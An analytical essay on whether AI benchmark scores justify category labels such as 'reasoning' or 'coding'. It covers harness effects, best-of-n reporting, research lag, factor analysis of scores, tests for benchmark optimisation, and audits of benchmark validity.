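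OpenAI had already argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly under the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model generates).

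ARC Prize prefers a plain harness that treats every company's model alike, and it thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI prefers a harness that matches ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where both features are on. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so part of the gap may come from familiarity with the harness. Familiarity may also have helped the model that Zou and colleagues trained and tested in Terminus 2.

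The 62.7 per cent score can be used to compare models under the same conditions. Astra was far ahead of Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent, and of Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July, before ARC Prize began reporting both harnesses. The 99.9 per cent score is evidence of what Astra can do for someone who uses it with OpenAI's own context management. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

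The 99.9 per cent isn't directly comparable with scores from the Standard harness. OpenAI nevertheless lists 99.9, 7.8 and 30.2 per cent in the same row of its table, with a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

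TNW's headline goes a little too far, though. Sol had very similar features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent. The games were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without a large improvement in the model. The harness clearly mattered too, since Astra still scored 96.7 per cent under the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard result.

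"Abstract reasoning" is an incomplete name for what the test measures if memory management can move a score by 37 points. The Standard score depends partly on how well a model chooses what to write down, and the adapter score depends partly on how well OpenAI's software preserves earlier work. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

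### Publishing the best of several results

The highest of several noisy scores tends to include lucky noise, as in the simplest form of Goodhart's law, and the effect grows with the number of scores. Suppose n versions of a model have the same true ability G, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected highest score is G + σe_n, where e_n is 0 for one version, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

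If every version of a model has a true leaderboard rating of 1,300 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer who tests one version should expect a rating of 1,300. One who tests 27 and publishes the best should expect about 1,320. The bias comes from leaving out the other 26 results, though all 27 may have been measured honestly. A fresh test of the winner would on average give a rating of 1,300.

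OpenAI's rule of reporting the best result at any effort level is a mild case of this. Astra's six scores under the adapter ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. The highest came from "high" effort, while "max" gave 98.6, so the choice makes little practical difference here.

The practice drew much more attention on Chatbot Arena, a public website that rates models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also asked anonymous models on the site who had made them, to find out which companies were testing unreleased versions, and identified 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. The site let providers test such variants without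 publishing every score.

To show how much noise there was to exploit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings 17 points apart. They also found that access to the site's data was very uneven. They estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

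Training on that data can raise a model's benchmark scores. When the researchers increased the share of arena data in a small model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model's rating on the public site would have risen.

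The Llama 4 launch had already shown a more serious problem than noise, which is that an advertised score can come from a different version of the model than the one released. Meta advertised an arena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement noted. The version Meta released for download ranked 32nd when the arena later tested it.

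The arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. But they rejected much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, saying it contained factual errors. In their view, a provider that submits few variants is not treated unfairly when another submits many, and there is no point in publishing scores for models the public can't use.

If the variants really differ, choosing the highest-rated one will often select a better model, at least by the voters' standards. Votes collected after release will also gradually correct a rating that started too high by chance. But more votes can't correct a rating that belongs to a different version from the one people download, and they can't show whether a model has become more capable or just better suited to the voters' tastes. Publishing the number of variants tested would help readers account for chance in the ratings,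 and it would take providers very little effort.

### Older models and weak settings in academic papers

Launch tables mostly show the best result a developer can obtain. Academic papers often understate what models can do, because they test an older or cheaper model with few tools and then draw conclusions about "AI". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines how common this practice is. It started with 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords for language models, and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated such models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

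One study compared the models in each paper with the best model publicly available when the tests took place. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with full text gave a date for their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may be more careful about choosing a model, so the true figure for the whole literature could well lie between 3.52 points and the estimate for all the papers.

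Unreported settings make the problem worse. Many recent models can run with extended reasoning on or off, but only 21.2 per cent of the full-text papers on these models reported which setting they used. In the abstracts, which many people read instead of the paper, the figure was 2.2 per cent. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts framed their conclusions as being about AI in general. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" cannot tell that the researchers tested a small model without reasoning or web search.

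The audit doesn't show that these papers reached the wrong conclusions, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and some failures might have persisted. Slow publication and limited access to expensive models may explain much of the lag. If hospitals are still using an older model, it is the right one to test. But it is a mistake to treat its failure as a limit on what current systems can do.

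### What a report should disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist for papers that test language models. A reader who wants to assess a category label needs some of the same details, plus a few about how the developer chose its results:

- the exact model version and the date of the test, including any safeguards removed and any second model that answered in its place
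- the harness, the tools, the handling of memory, and any limits on time or turns
- the reasoning effort, and whether the developer fixed it in advance or chose it after seeing the scores
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
- the company that ran the model, if it wasn't the developer
- the grader, the version of the benchmark, and any tasks the tester left out or changed
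- the number of model versions tested, and the benchmarks in the same category that the developer ran but didn't report
- the source of each rival's score, and any difference in the settings behind it
- what the developer means by the category name, and why these tests are evidence for it

Developers already provide many of the technical details. OpenAI's footnotes and Google's methodology document cover several, and Meta lists the individual test problems it repaired. It is harder to find out how many results developers left unpublished or why they chose a category name, and a reader can't work out either from the scores.

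## How training to a category can make the category look valid

Disclosing every setting behind a score doesn't establish whether the category name is right. Training for a category makes this harder to judge because it tends to raise scores on all the category's tests. When the same models then score best across the tests, this looks like convergent evidence that the tests measure one capability. Kalaitzidis argues that the process can also change what people mean by the capability.

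### The argument in steps

His argument starts with the choices benchmark designers make. They have to decide which performances count as evidence of a capability and which would show its absence, and these decisions amount to a theory of the capability. For example, designers who mark only the final answers to olympiad problems in effect treat mathematical reasoning as the ability to reach correct answers to well-posed questions.

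People take good benchmark performance as sufficient evidence of the capability, which is the transferability assumption. Developers therefore work on raising performance, and they improve the benchmark designers' version of the capability. Over time, researchers keep the parts of the concept that benchmarks can detect and drop the rest, which Kalaitzidis calls "lossy compression". This is circular because both the systems and the definition of the capability are fitted to the test.

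He expects this to produce systems he calls behaviourally approximate. Under the benchmark's conditions, their outputs resemble those of a capable system, but they lack the mechanism the capability requires. He also expects a "structural ceiling", a limit on what the field can achieve or even recognise as an achievement. When a system fails outside the test, engineers respond with more data and longer training. In his account, this only improves the system within the assumptions that led to the failure.

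### How much support each step has

The first step, in which people treat performance as capability, describes some machine-learning research fairly well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the field's main standard of justification, that a new algorithm should beat the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. But a researcher can follow this rule without believing anything about wider capability, since beating the previous result only shows that the new method is better at that task.

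People outside research are often sceptical of benchmarks. *Compass and certificate*, by Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, describes interviews that Hardy and colleagues published in 2025 with people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for important decisions. Some said the same of benchmarks their own organisations had built.

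There is more evidence for the second step, that developers optimise for the test. They have several ways of turning a benchmark into a training target. In *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht treats this as almost automatic, writing that once people declare their expectations and metrics, "everything becomes optimization". In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can also steer a whole field. Around 2000, a method called the support vector machine looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, so researchers shifted their attention to it and away from the networks that later became the basis of modern AI.

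Some of the same history is evidence against an invisible ceiling, because benchmark scores exposed the limits of established approaches. Statistical methods dominated machine translation for decades, until neural systems had enough data and computing power to overtake them. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually validated the neural systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes an older case, in which a 1987 speech benchmark from the US military's research agency showed that the most advanced AI systems did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

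Kalaitzidis could reply that the winners and losers were judged by the same standard, performance on new examples similar to those in training, so the theory behind the tests never changed. This reply has some force for a loosely defined capability such as reasoning, but less for translation, because anyone who reads both languages can judge a translation without a benchmark.

The third step, in which the definition comes to fit the test, has the least evidence. A category score does depend on which tests are included. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* says that "Coding" in the firm's index consists of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, while "Science" consists of Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and a hard subset of CritPt v2. But the firm also lists 14 older evaluations as "legacy", including earlier versions of three of these four tests. If Terminal-Bench 2.1 had come to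 define coding, a nearly perfect score on it would have meant that models could code, and nobody would have had grounds to replace it.

OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. *The Automated Understudy* reports that the company said gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it in training. OpenAI could say this only because it had some idea of coding ability that didn't depend on the test.

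A weaker version of the third step is more plausible. Developers replace individual tests, but the new ones usually have the same form. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, it is often unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well. A harder coding benchmark of the usual form still leaves out these difficulties. Developers may keep using this form partly because better tests are hard to invent. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer playbook for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

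If people gradually stopped counting the parts of coding that benchmarks omit as coding, Kalaitzidis would be right about the category even though no single test had defined it. He doesn't show that this has happened, since his only worked example is an audit of one research proposal. Showing this would require something like a comparison of how researchers used the word "reasoning" before and after reasoning benchmarks became popular.

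### Broad capability or success under test conditions

Training a model on competition problems can give it mathematical skill, skill specific to the test, or both. If the mathematical skill is broad, the model will also be better at finding gaps in a proof, or at turning a vague practical problem into equations.

If training to the benchmark created the broad capability, as hoped, "mathematical reasoning" has become a more accurate label for what the score shows. The label has become less accurate, despite the higher score, if training only produced success under the test conditions. Evaluators have to change those conditions to find out which happened.

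Real training probably produces some gains that carry over to other tasks and some that don't. An Alibaba model trained on terminal tasks also improved on simulated office work and food delivery, whereas an Apple model aimed at WinoGrande scored barely above chance on exam questions.

Kalaitzidis sets a stricter standard. He thinks a claim about a capability is often a claim about a mechanism, so a system that produces the right outputs in the wrong way does not have the capability. In one of his examples, a system might match human learning speed through either brute-force optimisation or real adaptation to feedback from its surroundings, and a test that records only the speed can't distinguish them.

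Many philosophers and engineers would disagree. On a functionalist view, a system has a capability if it behaves in every condition like a system that has it, whatever its internal mechanism. A company buying the system would also have little reason to care about the mechanism unless it affects how the system behaves when conditions change.

Kalaitzidis says people should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as criteria based on mechanisms. He has not run that comparison, and he describes his criteria as candidates that still need empirical work. He also concedes that the open-ended environments he favours, such as large sandbox video games, could become proxies themselves if developers trained for them.

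### One correlation, two explanations

Training can produce misleading agreement between tests even if nobody changes their definitions. Suppose many models take two tests, and each score is the sum of a skill and an effect of preparation. Across models, each skill has a variance (a measure of how much the models differ) of 1, each preparation effect has variance v, and all the skills and effects are independent.

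In case A, the tests measure unrelated skills, such as translating Welsh and solving chess puzzles. Both tests use a multiple-choice format that some developers have practised more than others. The scores are S₁ + P and S₂ + P, where S₁ and S₂ are the skills and P is the shared effect of preparation. The scores have only P in common, so their covariance is P's variance, v. Each score has variance 1 + v, so their correlation is v/(1 + v).

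In case B, both tests measure algebra, one with word problems and the other with equations. Developers prepare for them separately, so the scores are S + P₁ and S + P₂. The scores share only the skill, S, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/(1 + v).

| Variance of preparation (v) | Case A: two skills, shared preparation | Case B: one skill, separate preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
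| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When v is 1, the correlation is 0.5 in both cases, so someone who has only the scores can't tell which case produced it. But a category name that implies the two tests measure one skill is right in case B and wrong in case A. When v is 4, the correlations are misleading, because the two unrelated skills appear closely related and the two algebra tests appear hardly related.

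Giving every model the same preparation would distinguish case A from case B. Preparation would no longer contribute to the differences between models, so the correlation would fall to 0 in case A and rise to 1 in case B. Real results would be less clear, because scores also contain random error and most pairs of tests probably share some skill as well as some preparation.

In Artificial Analysis' index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts towards "Coding" and Terminal-Bench-Science towards "Science", but both consist of terminal tasks. A developer that trains heavily on terminal work may therefore improve both scores, whether or not its model gets better at science.

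Training can make scores in two subjects correlate even when each score accurately measures its subject. Suppose some companies train their models hard on both law and chemistry, while others neglect both. Scores in the two subjects will rise and fall together across companies. This correlation gives no reason to think that law and chemistry draw on one capability, because it comes from how much each company invests in training.

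### What factor analysis finds behind the scores

Researchers often analyse tables of benchmark scores using factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis. Both summarise many scores with a few combined ones that capture as much as possible of what the original scores share or how they vary. The first principal component is the combined score that accounts for the most variation. If it accounts for most of the differences between models, people tend to interpret it as general ability.

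This kind of analysis can be applied to both cases by extending them to ten tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variance. When v is 1, r is 0.5 in both cases, so the first component's share is 55 per cent. Ten unrelated skills with shared preparation would therefore produce as strong a "general ability" as ten tests of a single skill with separate preparation. If preparation were equal, the share would fall to 10 per cent in case A and rise to 100 per cent in case B.

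Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, analysed 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. For the models as released, the first component accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. The share rose to 86 per cent when every model received the same practice for each test, which fits case B better than case A. Differences in preparation for particular tests seem to have hidden some of what the models' scores had in common.

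This doesn't settle what the first component is. The models still differed in size and pretraining after the extra practice, and Zhang and colleagues found that the component closely followed pretraining compute. More compute might produce one general ability that helps with every test, or it might improve many separate abilities at once, which would be case A with compute in place of preparation. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

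A dominant first component counts against category labels because it leaves little for separate categories to explain. Zhang and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the models as released, the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55, while the average for all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52. Knowing that two tests were both about mathematics was therefore little help in predicting how well their rankings would agree.

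The smaller components can be just as hard to interpret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explained most of the variance. The first resembled general capability. The second combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Claude models often have this profile. It probably reflects Anthropic's training priorities more than how abilities are organised in AI models generally.

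### The Rosetta Stone test

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, also tested whether models appear more capable on benchmarks that AI companies care about. (Google DeepMind funded the research.) They began by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

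METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The capability estimates, which give each model a single number, accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's figures, compared with 75 per cent for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. This agreement between the two measures is useful evidence for a general factor, but Lee points out that METR's tasks are also well-defined and easy to verify, so shared preparation could explain part of it.

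To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues classified a benchmark as "optimized-for" if OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral had ever publicly reported a score on it. By this rule, 26 benchmarks on their list were optimized for, including SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, and 15 were not.

The benchmarks that companies don't report tend to be newer and harder. To make the groups comparable, the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine in the optimised-for group, and they compared these with the ten from the other group that had results for the most models. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. The two sets of estimates needed a common reference point, so one benchmark at a time served as an anchor in both groups, and the researchers averaged the results over all the anchors. (The paper refers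 to 20 anchors, although the two groups contain 19 benchmarks.)

Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth, or about two and a half months. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-values, which give the chance of a gap at least this large under random division, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The researchers report no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

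This is evidence against the suspicion that many models owe their standing to a few advertised tests and would do much worse on the rest. It is weaker evidence that no gaming took place, because the gap is in the direction gaming would produce, and with so few benchmarks in each group, a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance. The researchers also tried to exclude models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark. This suited their main aim of measuring general capability, but it removed some of the cases in which gaming would have been easiest to see.

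The classification is rough, too. A company can report a score on a test it didn't train for, or train for a test and never report the score. Once one company reports a benchmark, it also counts as optimised for in every other company's models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several of them did worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. An average over all companies could hide such differences.

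Some benchmarks in different groups also resemble each other closely. OSWorld and OSUniverse both test agents that operate a computer, but only OSWorld counts as optimised for. Training for OSWorld would probably help with OSUniverse too, and comparing the two groups can't reveal preparation that helps both equally. If broad practice adds 0.5 units to a model's estimated capability on every benchmark, and narrow practice adds another 0.12 on the optimised-for ones, the estimates rise by 0.62 for the optimised-for group and 0.5 for the other. The difference would be 0.12 however much broad practice added.

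Practice for one group can disappear from the estimates if it helps every model equally. The formula depends on capability (C) minus difficulty (D), and the researchers estimate the difficulty of every benchmark except the anchor from the scores themselves. If practice adds an amount δ to every model's capability on one of these benchmarks, then C + δ − D equals C − (D − δ), so the scores are equally consistent with better-prepared models and an easier benchmark. The method is therefore much better at detecting practice that some models have had and others have not.

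The result is compatible with Kalaitzidis's argument for the same reason. He is concerned with assumptions that almost all benchmarks share, such as the assumption that well-defined tasks can reveal a capability. Comparing two groups of benchmarks can't test an assumption built into both.

### Rankings and absolute levels

Hardt, a co-author of the train-before-test study, works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but still thinks they are worth saving. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He wants a theory of when and why benchmarks work, which is the subject of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

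In his essay "The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks", Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, and that their absolute scores are much less dependable. His evidence comes largely from image recognition. Popular models ranked in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as they did on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the order was again the same.

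Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new sets, but their ranking stayed almost the same. A company choosing between two image classifiers could therefore have used the original benchmark to identify the better one, but not to predict how many mistakes it would make.

Hardt thinks language models threaten the rankings as well. The ImageNot researchers trained every model on the same data, whereas language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more for the test. He compares this to choosing between a better student and a better-prepared one. He prefers to give every model the same training for the test before comparing them. That makes sense for a company that plans to train the model further,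 but a company that wants to use it immediately for the tested task may prefer the better-prepared model.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a separate problem, which Hardt compares to the problems of voting systems. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A wins the first task and model B wins the other two, so B leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67 for A. Then two weaker models join, which finish between A and B on the first task and behind both on the others. A's average stays at 1.67, but B drops to fourth on the first task and its average becomes 2. A now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders, and that more varied tasks necessarily make a benchmark more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

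He is less sure how well benchmarks will work once models outperform the people who grade them. Developers can use other models as judges, but these judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct the bias with a few human-checked answers. However, when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

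A reliable ranking would show that the leading model is likely to stay ahead on similar tests, but not that the category's name is right. The lead could come from training that prepared the model for all of those tests as easily as from a skill they all require. If models ranked in the same order on every benchmark, separate rankings for coding, reasoning and science would be hard to justify.

Koyejo distinguishes using a benchmark as a compass, which shows developers whether they are improving, from using it as a certificate that a system is ready. A developer who follows a misleading score usually loses a training cycle, but when an unready system passes a test and reaches the public, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A product team can run a trial before committing, but regulators usually can't, and they also have to expect companies to optimise for whatever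 threshold the rules set.

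## Checking whether the test matches the capability it is named for

To check whether a test matches its label, evaluators first have to decide what they mean by the capability and what results would show that a model lacks it. Otherwise, a developer can defend the label against almost any result, for example by counting a solved olympiad problem as reasoning and dismissing a failed one as unrepresentative.

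### General ability and finite tests

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that some capabilities, such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding", are too broad for any dataset to test, because every dataset is finite and comes from particular people, places and times. They compare benchmarks for these capabilities to a museum in the Sesame Street picture book that inspired their title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but when the Muppet Grover has walked through odd collections such as the Carrot Room, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

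Two examples are ImageNet, a set of labelled images, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. ImageNet's creators took its labels from 12 branches, including fish, tool and flower, of an existing database of English words. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and about 1 per cent from China. GLUE's designers collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds, such as licences and awkward formats. The final set left out pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. A high GLUE score shows that a model can do the tasks in the set, but nobody had derived them from a theory of what understanding a language involves.

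A finite benchmark can measure a broad capability if its tasks are a fair sample of that capability. A poll of a thousand people can give a good estimate of how millions will vote because pollsters know which population they are sampling. Nobody has a comparable list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can tell whether a benchmark samples them fairly. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem.

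The argument is therefore strongest against undefined categories and much weaker against a claim such as "can add any two six-digit numbers", where an evaluator can sample from the whole range. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* similarly attributes the limits of benchmarking to how well people justify their inferences from scores, not to the benchmarks themselves. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as studying a system's errors or writing question sets that each test one aspect of the problem.

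### What 445 benchmark papers left out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers do this groundwork. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the capability, tasks, scoring and claims.

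| What the benchmark paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the capability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8 per cent were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the papers gave a definition that most researchers would accept. When Bean and colleagues told general readers that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, they were probably counting some of the contested definitions as unclear.

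Designers could also justify their tasks without random sampling by choosing them to cover a range they had defined, and 55.2 per cent chose at least some tasks this way. But at least 27 per cent relied partly on material that was easy to obtain, and 12.3 per cent used only such material. The AIME mathematics competition shows why this matters. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those problems is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

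The lack of statistics makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of four percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model could easily be luck.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of the conferences, and those may be better or worse.

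Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the capability, keep unrelated skills out of the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. They should acknowledge the weaknesses of any dataset they reuse, prepare for contamination, and use statistics to compare models. They should also analyse the errors models make and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. Defining the capability and analysing errors are especially useful for checking whether a benchmark fits its category name. The definition can state what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. If an error analysis shows that models mostly fail because they misread the required answer format, the benchmark partly tests whether models can follow formats.

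### A four-step audit

Kalaitzidis proposes that evaluators start from the claim about a capability and look at the benchmark only later. They first state the claim as people actually use it, then work out what the claim assumes about the capability. From those assumptions, they derive what a system would have to be able to do and under what conditions a test could reveal it. Finally, they ask whether a simpler system without the capability could also pass the test.

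Kalaitzidis's own example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. One of its proposed tests compares how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis points out that the proposal invokes cybernetics, a theory in which a learner corrects itself through feedback from its surroundings. If autonomous learning requires this feedback, evaluators should interrupt it and see whether learning suffers, because counting attempts doesn't show whether the system relies on it.

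The same steps apply to "reasoning" as measured by GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, describes the problems as useful for probing the informal reasoning of language models, so the claim might be that a model with a high score can reason about everyday quantities.

That claim assumes the model works out its answer from the facts in the problem. Suppose a baker spends £10 on flour and sells 12 loaves at £3 each, for a profit of £26. A model that reasons should change its answer if the flour costs £15, and keep the same answer if the problem also mentions that she has two sisters. It should also handle familiar operations in an unfamiliar order. A suitable test would vary the relevant facts, add irrelevant ones, and combine steps in new ways.

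A GSM8K response counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. A simpler system could pass many such problems by recognising a common template, multiplying two of the numbers and subtracting the third. It would get the baker's £26 right but might go wrong when the problem mentions the sisters. GSM8K's creators had their writers vary the problems to make templates less useful, so it is unclear how far such a system would get, but a high score alone doesn't rule out this shortcut.

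So the audit supports a claim about school word problems better than a claim about reasoning. Bean and colleagues reach much the same conclusion when they assess GSM8K against their own recommendations. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics but want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. They also point out that the problems require reading comprehension, and suggest rating how much of each skill each problem requires.

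Evaluators can sometimes carry out the last step by building the simpler system. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict the answers to benchmark questions. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioner.) In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) needed only a program that always gives the same answer, which they ran on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe.

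R-Judge's headline score is F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and R is recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). Because 52.7 per cent of R-Judge's records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Scoring by balanced accuracy would remove this problem. It averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so the same program would get 0.5, no better than guessing.

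### Whether the mechanism matters

Functionalists would object to the audit's requirement of a mechanism, since they would say that a model that solved every variation of the baker's problem was reasoning about it. Evaluators can answer this objection by using the last step to check whether a system could pass the test and then fail in other conditions that the claim covers. The template system would still fail the audit, because it breaks down when someone mentions the sisters. Evaluators could show this without settling what reasoning is. They could no longer criticise a system that behaves perfectly by the wrong means, but it is hard to see what practical decision would depend on that.

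The results may also depend on who does the audit, because two evaluators could derive different requirements from the same claim. Kalaitzidis expects independent researchers to reach comparable requirements, but he treats disagreement as a finding rather than a defect. Disagreement can reveal that people mean different things by "reasoning", but if it never counts against the procedure, no result could show that the procedure is unreliable.

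Kalaitzidis has not yet compared his criteria with ordinary benchmarks. A fair comparison would have several teams separately audit the same claim and write down the tests they derive. An evaluator would then check whether those tests are better than an ordinary benchmark at predicting how models behave in new conditions.

### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing what each question requires helps to predict which questions a model will get right. The paper rates the demands of questions and does not look for mechanisms inside models, so its results bear on only part of Kalaitzidis's argument.

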